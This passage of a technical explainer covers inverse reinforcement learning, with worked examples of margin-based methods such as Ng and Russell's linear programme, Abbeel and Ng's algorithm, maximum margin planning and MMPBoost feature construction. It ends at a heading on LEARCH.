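# Margin-based inverse reinforcement learning with constructed nonlinear features, and its assumption of an optimal demonstrator

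## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why does it need nonlinear features?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, a numerical account of what someone is trying to achieve, from how that person behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem to machine learning in 2000. Researchers have since used IRL to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres and to predict taxi drivers' routes (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model of route preferences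 with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Learning a reward is useful because writing one by hand is hard. A driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb, a slight preference for the middle lane and a dislike of changing lanes too often. A hand-written reward needs an exact number for each of these. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could supply the numbers. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the machine's behaviour looks right. Demonstrating good driving is much easier than specifying a reward for it.

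### The forward problem and the inverse one

IRL papers nearly always describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state. It also has a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state (or to each state-action pair), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. On a simulated highway, the state might record the car's lane, its speed and the vehicles around it. The actions change lane or speed, and the transition probabilities include the chance that a lane change fails. Planning papers often work with costs, which are negative rewards.

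A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states visited in turn and E is the average over chance events. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds.

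In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward function is unknown. The algorithm receives the rest of the MDP, usually including the transition probabilities, and a set of demonstrations, which record the states someone visited and the actions they took. It has to find the reward function that best explains these demonstrations. Most papers call the person who gave them the "expert", but the term "demonstrator" doesn't imply that they are skilled.

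### Too many rewards fit

A reward of zero in every state is consistent with any demonstrated behaviour, because every policy then has a return of zero, making them all optimal.

The mathematics makes the trouble plain. Label the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in each state is called a₁. Ng and Russell proved that this policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

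in every entry, a condition that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) reproduces. P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities under the two actions, I is the identity matrix, and R lists the reward of each state. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of following the demonstrator's policy from each state, so the inequality compares the places a₁ leads to with the places a leads to. R = 0 satisfies it with equality. And if some R satisfies it, so does 10R.

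Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed, and every IRL method needs another rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell preferred a reward under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by as much as possible, with a penalty on large rewards. Later methods developed this into the margin principle, under which the demonstration must beat every alternative by a set amount. Without such a rule, the result can depend partly on how the solver breaks ties. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, fix the scale of the reward in advance, which excludes the zero reward but still allows a constant one, so a solver may return a constant reward.

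Even after constant rewards are ruled out, many reward functions explain the same behavior. For any function h that assigns a number to each state, we can add γE[h(s′)] − h(s) to the reward for taking an action in state s, where s′ is the next state, without changing the optimal policy. In the expected discounted return, the h term added on entering each state cancels the one subtracted on leaving it. Only −h(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state s₀, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

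Rawat and Rust point out that the cancellation fails if the transition probabilities change, because the average over s′ uses the old ones. Two rewards that fitted the demonstration equally well then predict different behaviour. For example, a learned reward might include a bonus for pressing the brake, because braking on a dry road leads to a safe speed. The reward would still include that bonus on ice, where braking no longer has that effect.

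### Linear rewards and feature expectations

The usual way to narrow the field is to restrict the form of the reward. The designer chooses some features, which are numbers measured from the state, such as the current speed or the distance to the next car. Write f(s) for the list of feature values in state s. A linear reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w·f(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s)

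and the algorithm only has to find the weights w. The saving can be large. One of Abbeel and Ng's test problems was a grid of 128 by 128 cells, which they divided into 64 blocks with one feature per block. That leaves 64 unknown weights where a free choice of reward would have 16,384 unknowns.

Linearity also simplifies the value of a policy. Put w·f(s) into the formula for V(π), and the weights come out of the average:

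V(π) = w·E[f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + …] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. The policy affects its value only through these totals, so two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value under every choice of w, including the unknown true one. If the feature expectations are within ε of each other and w has length at most 1, the values differ by at most ε.

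Abbeel and Ng used this fact to build an algorithm that searches for a policy whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's. Such a policy performs about as well as the demonstrator under the true reward, even if the algorithm never finds that reward. They assumed the demonstrator was trying to maximise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding". The number of demonstrations the algorithm needs grows with the number of features, not the number of states.

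All of this depends on the true reward being a weighted sum of the features in the list.

### The driver and the police car

Suppose a driver likes going fast but wants to avoid speeding tickets. The driver's reward is +1 for going fast with no police near, −1 for going fast near police, and 0 for going slowly in either case. The designer has supplied two features, "fast" and "police near", each equal to 1 when true and 0 when false.

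| Situation | True reward | Linear reward: w₁·fast + w₂·police | With the conjunction: 1·fast + 0·police − 2·(fast and police) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no police | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, police near | 0 | w₂ | 0 |
| Fast, no police | +1 | w₁ | 1 |
| Fast, police near | −1 | w₁ + w₂ | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The second row forces w₂ = 0 and the third forces w₁ = 1, so the last row gets +1 when it should get −1. Adding a constant to the reward does not help, because the first row forces the constant to be zero. In any linear reward, speeding up changes the total by w₁ whether or not a police car is there, but for this driver the sign of the change depends on whether one is there. Adding a third feature, equal to 1 only when both of the others are, with a weight of −2 makes the reward fit every row.

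Sometimes no linear reward, even one with inaccurate values, can single out the right driving. Suppose a coin toss decides at each step whether police are near, whatever the driver does. The best policy is then always to go fast if w₁ is positive and always to go slowly if it is negative. Only w₁ = 0 makes the careful driver optimal, but then speed makes no difference, so the reckless driver is also optimal, as under a reward of zero everywhere.

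Feature expectations have the same limitation. Suppose one driver goes fast only when no police are near, and another only when they are. With γ = 0.9, both accumulate 5 units of "fast" and 5 units of "police near", so any reward linear in these two features gives both drivers the same value. Under the true reward, the first driver's value is +5 and the second's is −5. Adding the conjunction "fast and police near" as a feature distinguishes the drivers, because the first accumulates none of it and the second accumulates 5 units.

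Abbeel and Ng allow for a reward that is only roughly linear. In that case, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error in the linear fit. This bound helps when the error is small, but here any linear reward is off by at least 0.5 on at least one of the four cases, on a scale from −1 to +1.

The example simplifies a standard test. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun simulated a three-lane highway on which a car could travel at up to four times the speed of traffic. Their demonstrator drove as fast as possible but avoided going more than twice as fast as traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle.

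### Features that carry over to new roads

Learning a reward is useful mainly because the reward should still apply when the environment changes, while a copied policy often does not. Traffic is different on every trip, so a car that replays the demonstrator's moves will soon hit something, but a car with a reward can plan new moves for the new conditions. Arora and Doshi note that even a small change in the noise of the environment can make a learned policy unusable.

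But the reward has to depend on the right features. If the police always waited by a certain bridge on the training road, a penalty for speeding at the bridge would explain the demonstrations just as well as a penalty for speeding near police. On a road where the police wait elsewhere, only the penalty for speeding near police would produce sensible driving.

Levine and his co-authors tested this by learning a reward on one random highway and applying it to four new ones. They measured how much true reward was lost by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. With yes-or-no features, their nonlinear method beat earlier methods modestly on the original highway and by a wide margin on the new ones. They concluded that the earlier methods had learned a reasonable reward but had not expressed it in the correct features. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because they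 deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards. They expected the older probabilistic methods to do about as well as theirs when given good linear features.

A designer could supply the right features for one driver and one police car. In general, though, the designer would have to know in advance which combinations of circumstances matter to the demonstrator, and finding that out is a large part of the purpose of IRL. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) separates atomic features, the basic measurements that a designer can list, from composite features, which are logical conjunctions of atomic features or their negations. Its version of the highway task has 31 atomic features: four for speed, three for lane and 24 for distances to other vehicles. Each can appear in a conjunction, appear negated or be left out, which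 gives 3³¹ combinations, more than 600 trillion. Many of these are redundant or contradictory, but too many remain to go through by hand.

Supplying every feature that might matter causes a different problem. A supplementary page to *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) gives results for a highway task in which the demonstrator averaged a speed of 2.375. A car trained by a linear margin method averaged 1.056, barely above the 1.053 of a random policy. A version that could build extra nonlinear features also averaged 1.056, which Levine and his colleagues attributed to the many irrelevant features in the list. So a method has to combine features and also discard most of them. How to choose features was still a research topic in 2024, when Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki wrote *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,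 although many researchers now let a neural network learn the reward.

Between 2006 and 2010, three methods, MMPBoost, LEARCH and FIRL, automated the construction of features while keeping the margin principle. In 2011, Levine and two colleagues, who had all worked on FIRL, objected that such methods "assume optimal expert behavior". It is therefore unclear whether these methods can learn the right reward from a driver who makes mistakes.

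## How does a margin single out one reward function?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) chose among the reward functions that fit the demonstrations by looking for one that "maximally differentiates" the demonstrated policy from others. Later papers kept this idea but compared whole policies, and then paths across a map, instead of single actions.

### Ng and Russell's linear programme

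Ng and Russell compare actions state by state. Any candidate reward R fixes the value of following the demonstrator's policy from each state. It also fixes the value of taking some other action once and then returning to that policy. The margin in a state is the value of the demonstrated action minus the value of the next-best action. Ng and Russell look for the reward that solves

maximise Σₛ margin(s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

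subject to two conditions: the demonstrated action must be optimal in every state, and no reward may exceed a fixed size R_max. After a standard rewriting everything here is linear in R, so ordinary linear-programming software can solve it. A constant reward has a margin of zero everywhere, so it loses to any reward with a positive score.

The cap R_max is needed because doubling a reward doubles all its margins. Its exact value hardly matters because, as Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, it affects the size of the non-zero rewards but not which states have them. The penalty λ matters more because it drives the reward to exactly zero in most states, and above a certain threshold the best solution is zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting λ just below that threshold to get the simplest reward that is still informative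 about the task.

Given the complete optimal policy for a 16 by 16 grid, the programme took 1.65 seconds to run, and the policy that was optimal for the learned reward matched the true optimal policy in 94 per cent of states. Real recordings are harder because the programme cannot handle inconsistent actions. If an animal pursues one subgoal after another, its actions may conflict, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the programme will then probably return the zero reward. To avoid this, they cut the recording into pieces and fit a separate reward to each.

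Ng and Russell had already relaxed the optimality condition in their version for large state spaces, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. According to Martin's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that version allows the demonstrated action to be worse than an alternative but counts the shortfall double. A demonstrated action that is better by 3 adds 3 to the score, and one that is worse by 3 subtracts 6.

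### Abbeel and Ng's separating direction

Abbeel and Ng compare whole policies. The feature expectations μ(π) make each policy a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and choosing the weights w means choosing a direction in that space. The algorithm starts from a random policy and looks for the direction in which the demonstrator's point μ_E is furthest ahead of every policy found so far:

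maximise t, subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for every earlier policy πⱼ, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

The algorithm then computes the optimal policy for the reward w·f(s), adds that policy to the list and repeats. The margin is t. Ng and Russell sum the margins over states, so a large margin in one state can compensate for a small one in another. In Abbeel and Ng's version, only the closest competing policy determines the margin.

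The largest margin t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest point that a random mixture of the earlier policies can reach. As the list of policies grows, the mixtures get closer to the demonstrator. The algorithm maximises t at every step but stops once t falls below a small tolerance ε. The final w is the direction of the small remaining gap, and there is no particular reason to read it as the demonstrator's reward. Abbeel and Ng also give a version that replaces the margin step with a simple geometric projection, which converged slightly faster on their 128-by-128 grid.

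The algorithm returns a list of policies. The designer can test them and pick one, or let the machine draw one at random at the start of each run. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell object that policies with matching feature expectations can behave very differently. For example, if a demonstrator drives fast half the time, tossing a coin to choose between a policy that always drives fast and one that always drives slowly gives the same expected total for the "fast" feature.

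### Margins between paths

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted a single cost function that a robot could use on new terrain in *Maximum Margin Planning*. An outdoor robot typically divides its map into cells, assigns a cost to each, and runs a shortest-path algorithm such as A* to find the route to its goal with the lowest total cost. Bagnell (2015) recalled in *An Invitation to Imitation* that the code that assigned these costs needed more changes and engineering effort than any other part of the system.

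In maximum margin planning, the training data consist of N maps, each with a start, a goal and a demonstrated path pᵢ. F(p) denotes the feature totals along a path p, and the cost of the path is w·F(p). Where actions have uncertain results, expected visits to each state and action replace the path, and the derivation is otherwise the same. A loss function Lᵢ(p) measures how much p differs from the demonstration. The simplest one counts the cells on p that the demonstration does not visit.

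The central requirement is that the demonstration must be cheaper than every alternative by at least that alternative's loss:

w·F(pᵢ) ≤ w·F(p) − Lᵢ(p) for every path p

For example, a map might have two routes to the goal. The demonstration crosses 4 road cells, and the alternative crosses 3 grass cells. None of the grass cells are on the demonstrated path, so the alternative's loss is 3. With a cost of r per road cell and g per grass cell, the requirement becomes 4r ≤ 3g − 3.

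When the margin scales with the loss, a path that strays from the demonstration by one cell must have a cost only 1 higher than the demonstration's, while a path that goes a completely different way must have a much higher cost. Ratliff et al. got somewhat better results with a smoother loss, which rises gradually with distance from the demonstrated path and so treats nearby paths as nearly correct.

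### One plan instead of billions of constraints

Even a small street grid of 20 by 20 blocks has about 138 billion shortest routes between opposite corners, and each route adds a constraint.

However, the left-hand side of the constraint is the same for every path, so if the inequality holds for the path with the smallest w·F(p) − Lᵢ(p), it holds for all of them. Because the loss is a sum over cells, w·F(p) − Lᵢ(p) is the cost of path p on a map where each cell's cost is reduced by its loss. The ordinary planner can find the cheapest path on this map in a single run, which is called loss-augmented planning.

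Suppose road and grass both cost 1 per cell. Subtracting the loss of 1 from each grass cell reduces its cost to 0, while road cells on the demonstrated path still cost 1. The alternative now costs 0 and the demonstration costs 4, so the constraint fails by 4. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues describe the discount as a handicap during training, because a demonstration that still has the lowest cost when everything else is discounted should have the lowest cost by a comfortable margin without the discount.

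The 2006 paper also describes a version that needs no planner. It replaces the minimum over paths with one inequality per state and action, so the whole problem becomes a quadratic programme whose size grows linearly with the size of the map. But solving this programme is at least as hard as solving a full linear programme for one MDP, and A* is usually much faster.

### Small weights and slack

The margin alone does not single out a reward function, because larger weights can always produce a larger gap. Suppose the cost weights are 0.6 for road and 1.3 for grass. The demonstration then has a total cost of 2.4 and the alternative 3.9, a gap of 1.5 where the constraint requires 3. Doubling both weights satisfies the constraint, but the ranking of paths stays the same, so the robot would drive as before. Maximum margin planning therefore uses the *smallest* weights that meet the margins.

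This also means that the units of the margin are arbitrary. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies IRL to the alignment of language models, notes that a constant margin can be rescaled together with the weights without affecting the solution. A learned grass cost of 1.3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other costs, not as an absolute measure of how strongly the demonstrator dislikes grass.

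Often no weights satisfy every constraint, so each demonstration gets a slack variable ζᵢ, an amount by which it may miss its margin at a price:

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ ζᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖²

subject to w·F(pᵢ) ≤ minₚ [w·F(p) − Lᵢ(p)] + ζᵢ for every i

The constant λ sets the exchange rate between small weights and small violations. (It plays a different part from the λ in Ng and Russell's programme, which penalises the reward in each state.)

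*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a current textbook, presents slack as the main advantage over Abbeel and Ng's optimisation, which can return zero weights and a zero margin when the demonstrator is suboptimal. According to the textbook, the problem with slack still yields an informative reward. This is true in many cases, because zero weights require enough slack to cover the largest loss of any path, and the objective penalises slack. In the road-and-grass example, zero weights need a slack of 3.

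But slack does not always prevent the collapse. Suppose a second demonstrator crosses the same map by the grass, and the road route has a loss of 4 relative to that demonstration. Let d be the cost of the grass route minus the cost of the road route. For any d between −4 and 3, the road demonstration needs a slack of 3 − d and the grass demonstration needs a slack of 4 + d. The total is 7 throughout this range, so the two demonstrations don't favor any set of weights within it. The penalty on size then pushes all the weights to zero, or to the lowest value the designer allows.

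### The final objective

Slack is costly, so at the best solution each ζᵢ is exactly as large as the violation it covers. Substituting the violation for ζᵢ removes the constraints and leaves a single function to minimise:

C(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ { w·F(pᵢ) − minₚ [w·F(p) − Lᵢ(p)] } + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Each term in curly brackets is the demonstration's cost minus the lowest loss-augmented cost among the candidate paths. It can't be negative, because the demonstration is one of those paths and has a loss of zero.

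The term also puts a ceiling on the robot's error. Let q be the path that the planner chooses at normal costs. Since q is the cheapest path, w·F(pᵢ) − w·F(q) is at least zero. The minimum in the formula is no greater than w·F(q) − Lᵢ(q). So the whole term is at least

w·F(pᵢ) − w·F(q) + Lᵢ(q) ≥ Lᵢ(q)

Driving the term down to 2, say, guarantees that the robot's path on that training map has a loss of at most 2.

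C is convex, so any local minimum is also global. Each term in curly brackets is the maximum of a set of linear functions of w, and such a maximum is always convex. When λ is greater than zero, the term (λ/2)‖w‖² makes C curve upwards in every direction, so exactly one w minimises it. Maximum margin planning therefore arrives at a single cost function. The loss fixes the scale of w, and the penalty on size selects the smallest of the weights that fit the demonstrations equally well.

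### The update

C has a kink wherever the cheapest loss-augmented path switches from one route to another, and at a kink there is no ordinary gradient. Ratliff and his co-authors use a subgradient instead, which is the slope of any linear function that touches C at the current w and never rises above it. To find one, run the planner on each loss-augmented map, call the resulting path pᵢ*, and compute

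g = (1/N) Σᵢ [F(pᵢ) − F(pᵢ*)] + λw

The update is then w ← w − αg, with step size α. It lowers the cost of features that are more common on the demonstrated path and raises the cost of those more common on the planner's path. Where the two paths have equal feature totals, only the λw term changes the weights. A final projection step moves any out-of-range weights back into the permitted range, because A* needs every cell to have a positive cost.

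In the road-and-grass example, the demonstration has feature totals of (4, 0) and the alternative has (0, 3). With no regularisation (λ = 0), the subgradient is (4, −3) while the margin is unmet, so a step of 0.1 lowers the road weight by 0.4 and raises the grass weight by 0.3.

| Weights (road, grass) | Demonstration | Alternative | Alternative minus its loss | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
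| (0.6, 1.3) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| (0.2, 1.6) | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 0 |

After one update, the demonstration is already the optimal path, and a method that checked only for this would stop there. But the gap is 1.5, less than the margin of 3, so the loss-augmented planner still returns the grass route and the weights change again. After the second update, the gap is 4, so the loss-augmented planner returns the demonstration, the subgradient is zero and learning stops.

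Without regularisation, the algorithm's final weights depend on its starting weights. For example, (5, 10) also satisfies 4r ≤ 3g − 3, so an algorithm that started there would never move. If λ = 1 and every cell must cost at least 0.1, the objective has a unique minimum at about (0.1, 1.13), where the alternative costs exactly 3 more than the demonstration. Raising λ to 6 moves the minimum to (0.1, 0.5). The demonstration then costs 0.4 and the alternative 1.5, so the robot still takes the road, but the gap is only 1.1 and slack covers the other 1.9.

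A subgradient step can make the objective worse, so the step sizes have to follow a schedule fixed in advance. With a small constant step, the weights quickly get near the minimum but may then keep moving around it. With steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the iteration number, they converge to the minimum, but more slowly. The 2006 paper also covers a learner that sees n maps one at a time. If some weights meet every margin and the regularisation is chosen to suit n, the total loss grows no faster than √(n(1 + ln n)), so the average loss per map tends to zero as n grows.

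### What it did on real maps

The 2006 experiments used overhead images and laser scans. In one, Ratliff and colleagues sorted the pixels of a satellite image into five colour classes and gave the algorithm a single example path. When the example followed a road, the planner followed roads in a part of the image it had not trained on, and when the example kept to the trees, so did the planner. The features were identical in both runs, so the difference came entirely from the demonstrations.

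They also compared maximum margin planning with two simpler methods, using laser data from a helicopter. The first was a classifier that predicted the next step directly from local features. It was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its paths matched the demonstrations badly. This is unsurprising, because if errors were independent, a classifier with 85 per cent accuracy would get all of a 20-step path right only about 4 per cent of the time. The second was a regression on hand-labelled costs. It did better than the classifier but still much worse than maximum margin planning, even though the person labelling the costs had already seen the maps that maximum margin planning produced. The comparison favours maximum margin planning, however, because it used the same loss that the method reduces in training.

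### The link to support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. Abbeel and Ng's margin step solves the same problem. The demonstrator's feature expectations are the only point in one group, and those of all the earlier policies make up the other. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and an off-the-shelf SVM solver can find it.

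Maximum margin planning generalises the SVM in a different way. Its optimisation problem would reduce to the standard SVM if a map had only two possible paths and the wrong one had a loss of 1. With more paths, each path acts as a class, and the planner compares a very large number of classes. The shortest w also gives the widest margin, because if the gap w·F(p) − w·F(pᵢ) has to be at least 1, dividing it by the length of w gives a geometric distance of at least 1/‖w‖.

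An SVM normally uses a fixed margin. In *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich tested whether scaling the margin with the loss improves handwritten word recognition. They trained three versions on 600 examples and tested them on 5,500. The version with the scaled margin generalised noticeably better than the one with a fixed margin of 1, and the one with no margin overfitted very quickly. The optimisation problem has the same form as in route planning, though the task is different. Bagnell later wrote that subgradient methods had become the standard way to train large SVMs, so the work on robots also influenced general machine learning.

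Variants of the same idea still appear. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, compares actions state by state, as Ng and Russell did, but uses an SVM's fixed margin of 1 and a separate slack for every state and alternative action. Work on inverse optimisation, which infers the objective behind observed decisions, has also led to a similar idea. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (2023) proposes the incentre, a kind of central point, of the set of cost vectors that fit the data, and relaxes that choice when the data are inconsistent. It links the resulting loss function to structured prediction, the branch of machine learning from which maximum margin planning came.

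### The units of the features matter

Penalising the length of w makes the result depend on the units in which the designer measures the features, which is a drawback. Suppose that each of the three grass cells is also one unit steep, while the road is flat and, for simplicity, carries no penalty. Either grass or steepness could explain why the demonstrator took the road. The shortest w that gives a gap of 3 assigns a weight of 0.5 to each.

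If steepness is recorded in units a tenth of the size, each grass cell has a steepness of 10 instead of 1. The smallest weights become about 0.01 for grass and 0.1 for steepness, so steepness now accounts for 99 per cent of the cost of each of those cells. Both sets of weights fit the same demonstration perfectly, but they give different costs for new terrain. A cell of flat grass has a cost of 0.5 under the original units and 0.01 under the new ones, so a robot trained with the new units would drive across a flat lawn at almost no cost.

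Margin methods are generally sensitive to how features are scaled. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) argue that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm requires the designer to know even the correct scale of each feature, which they consider unrealistic. Their own method adjusts the reward until the resulting policy matches the demonstrator's. It uses natural gradients, which measure each step by how much it changes the policy rather than the reward weights, so in the limit of small steps, rescaling the features does not change the path that learning takes.

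Rescaling every feature to a common range removes the most arbitrary differences, but it cannot supply a missing feature. In the police example, when police appear at random, no reward that is linear in "fast" and "police near" ranks careful driving above every alternative, so no choice of units, weights or λ can produce the margin.

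## How does boosting build a nonlinear cost function?

Linear maximum margin planning needs an extra feature to handle the police example. In *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, an overview of their project, Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues list feature selection among roboticists' most common complaints about machine learning. The group turned to boosting, which builds an accurate predictor by adding up many simple ones, such as small decision trees. Each new predictor corrects the errors of the sum so far. Mason and colleagues had shown in 1999 that boosting is a form of gradient descent that adjusts a whole function instead of a list of weights.

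### Gradient descent on a function

Let c be any function that turns the atomic features f(x) of a cell x into a cost. The maximum margin planning objective, without its penalty on size, becomes

C[c] = (1/N) Σᵢ { Σ c(f(x)) over cells x on pᵢ − minₚ Σ [c(f(x)) − lᵢ(x)] over cells x on p }

where lᵢ(x) is the loss of a single cell. Now raise the cost of one particular combination of features by a tiny amount. The first sum goes up once for every visit that the demonstration makes to such cells, and the second goes up once for every visit by the loss-augmented path. So the slope of the objective at that combination is

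(visits by the demonstration − visits by the loss-augmented path) / N

The functional gradient is the collection of these slopes, one for each combination of features. As in the linear update, we lower the cost of combinations that the demonstration visits more often than the planner's path, and raise the cost of those it visits less often.

Applied literally, this rule would be useless on new terrain because it changes the cost only at the exact feature values found along the paths, and two patches of grass almost never have exactly the same colour and slope. In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) call this an extreme form of overfitting.

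The remedy is to treat the gradient as a labelled data set. Each feature vector on the loss-augmented path gets the label y = +1 ("raise the cost here"), and each one on the demonstration gets y = −1 ("lower it"). An ordinary learning algorithm then looks for a simple function h that makes

Σⱼ nⱼ yⱼ h(fⱼ)

as large as possible, where nⱼ is the number of visits. If h can only return +1 or −1, this sum is the weight of the points that h gets right minus the weight of those it gets wrong, so the task is plain weighted classification. A regressor minimises the squared error Σⱼ nⱼ(yⱼ − h(fⱼ))² instead. In both cases h also has a value for cells that neither path visited, so the correction carries over to new ground. The last step adds a small multiple of h to the cost function, and the process repeats.

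### The police car again

Suppose a drive lasts 20 steps, and police are nearby on 10 of them whatever the driver does. The demonstrator drives fast on the 10 clear steps and slowly on the other 10. The current cost is 2 for a fast step and 4 for a slow one, and the loss is 1 for each step that differs from the demonstration. The loss-augmented planner then drives fast on all 20 steps.

| Situation | Starting cost | Demonstrated steps | Planned steps | Tree's output | Cost after round 1 | Cost after round 3 |
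|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no police | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Slow, police near | 4 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Fast, no police | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fast, police near | 2 | 0 | 10 | +1 | 3 | 3 |

The learner is a regression tree, which sorts inputs by yes-or-no tests and returns one number for each final group, or leaf. The best tree with three leaves splits on speed and then, among the fast steps, on police. The leaf for fast driving with no police has ten labels of +1 and ten of −1, which average to 0. With a step size of 1, the new cost is the old cost plus the tree's output. The tree combines two atomic features into the conjunction "fast and police near", and after three rounds every margin holds.

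In round 1, neither path contained a slow step without police, so the tree had no data for that situation and wrongly gave it the same −1 as slow driving near police. The second round repeated the mistake. By the third, the loss-augmented planner was choosing to drive slowly where there were no police, and the third tree had to raise that cost again, because boosting can correct such side effects only once they appear in the planner's path.

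### MMPBoost: the classifier becomes a feature

Adding trees directly to the cost can break the planner, because repeated outputs of −1 will eventually push some cost below zero, which A* does not allow. The projection step used in linear maximum margin planning is much harder to apply to an arbitrary function.

In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, published in 2006, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues therefore kept the linear method and used boosting only to supply it with features. Their algorithm, MMPBoost, repeats five steps:

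1. Fit linear weights to the current features with maximum margin planning, and compute the loss-augmented cost map.
2. Run the planner on that map.
3. Label the feature vectors on the planned path +1 and those on the demonstrated path −1.
4. Train a classifier or regressor on these labels, using the atomic features as input.
5. Apply it to every cell of every map, and add its output to the list of features.

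The linear fit in the next round then sets the new feature's weight and can revise the weights of all the earlier ones. If the current features already explain the demonstrations, the two paths largely coincide and the classifier has little to learn. Otherwise, the differences between the paths show where a new feature would help. Support vector machines usually become nonlinear through kernels, which compare examples in a richer feature space without computing its features one by one. The paper notes that kernels would work here too, but can need enormous amounts of memory and computation.

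Step 3 is also a weakness. Levine and colleagues point out that MMPBoost trains its classifiers only on the example path and the current best path, so the training ignores a new feature's effect on the rest of the state space. A tree can therefore fit both paths perfectly and still distort the cost of everything else. The slow step on the empty road is a small example.

### What MMPBoost learned

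Ratliff and his co-authors first gave MMPBoost very poor features, consisting only of a greyscale overhead image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. They trained the planner on paths a person had drawn in one region and tested it in another with similar terrain. The best cost map that linear maximum margin planning could find was almost uniformly high, so the planner chose a straight line. One reason is that if roads are mid-grey, trees dark and bare ground bright, a cost that is linear in brightness cannot be lowest on the roads. MMPBoost used regression trees with ten leaves and matched the human paths well. Its first constructed feature was largely a road detector, although nobody had labelled any roads. It also beat the linear method when the linear method had extra features that engineers had designed for this kind of image.

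The next test used 301 examples from several kilometres of remote-controlled driving over rough ground. The atomic features came from laser scanners and cameras, and covered a circle of 10 metres around the vehicle. The operator's intended path could not be observed, so Ratliff and colleagues assumed that at each moment the operator had planned exactly the next 10 metres the vehicle drove. MMPBoost started with the existing hand-designed features and added classification trees with eight leaves. Within a few rounds, its average loss fell below that of the robot's existing cost system, which had taken weeks of field tuning. In one case, the old system cut through dense woods to shorten the route, while the learned one stayed on a narrow path as the operator had. Ratliff and colleagues mention no held-out examples for this comparison, so part of the advantage may come from testing on the training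 data.

The demonstrator in the last experiment was a program, a footstep planner for a walking robot. It searches over individual foot placements, which produces good routes but takes too long for replanning while the robot is walking. The researchers ran this planner on random height maps and recorded where the robot's body went. They then trained a simple two-dimensional planner to reproduce those routes and used it as a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost that guides the footstep planner's search. The table gives the average factor by which this heuristic reduced the number of search nodes, compared with two older heuristics.

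| Robot and search method | Against straight-line distance | Against a hand-engineered cost map |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged, plain heuristic | 123 | 20 |
| Two-legged, heuristic multiplied by about 2.5 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Two-legged, search by heuristic alone | 273 | 6.4 |
| Four-legged, heuristic multiplied by about 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

A few very large gains inflate these averages. In the top left cell, for instance, the standard deviation is 271, more than twice the mean. But with the plain heuristic, the learned version was faster than both alternatives on all 90 held-out examples for the two-legged robot, and the routes cost about the same. With the multiplied heuristic, the usual choice in practice, its routes cost somewhat more than those found with straight-line distance. The authors attribute the smaller gains for the four-legged robot to orientation, which matters more for that robot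 and which a two-dimensional planner leaves out.

### LEARCH, step by step

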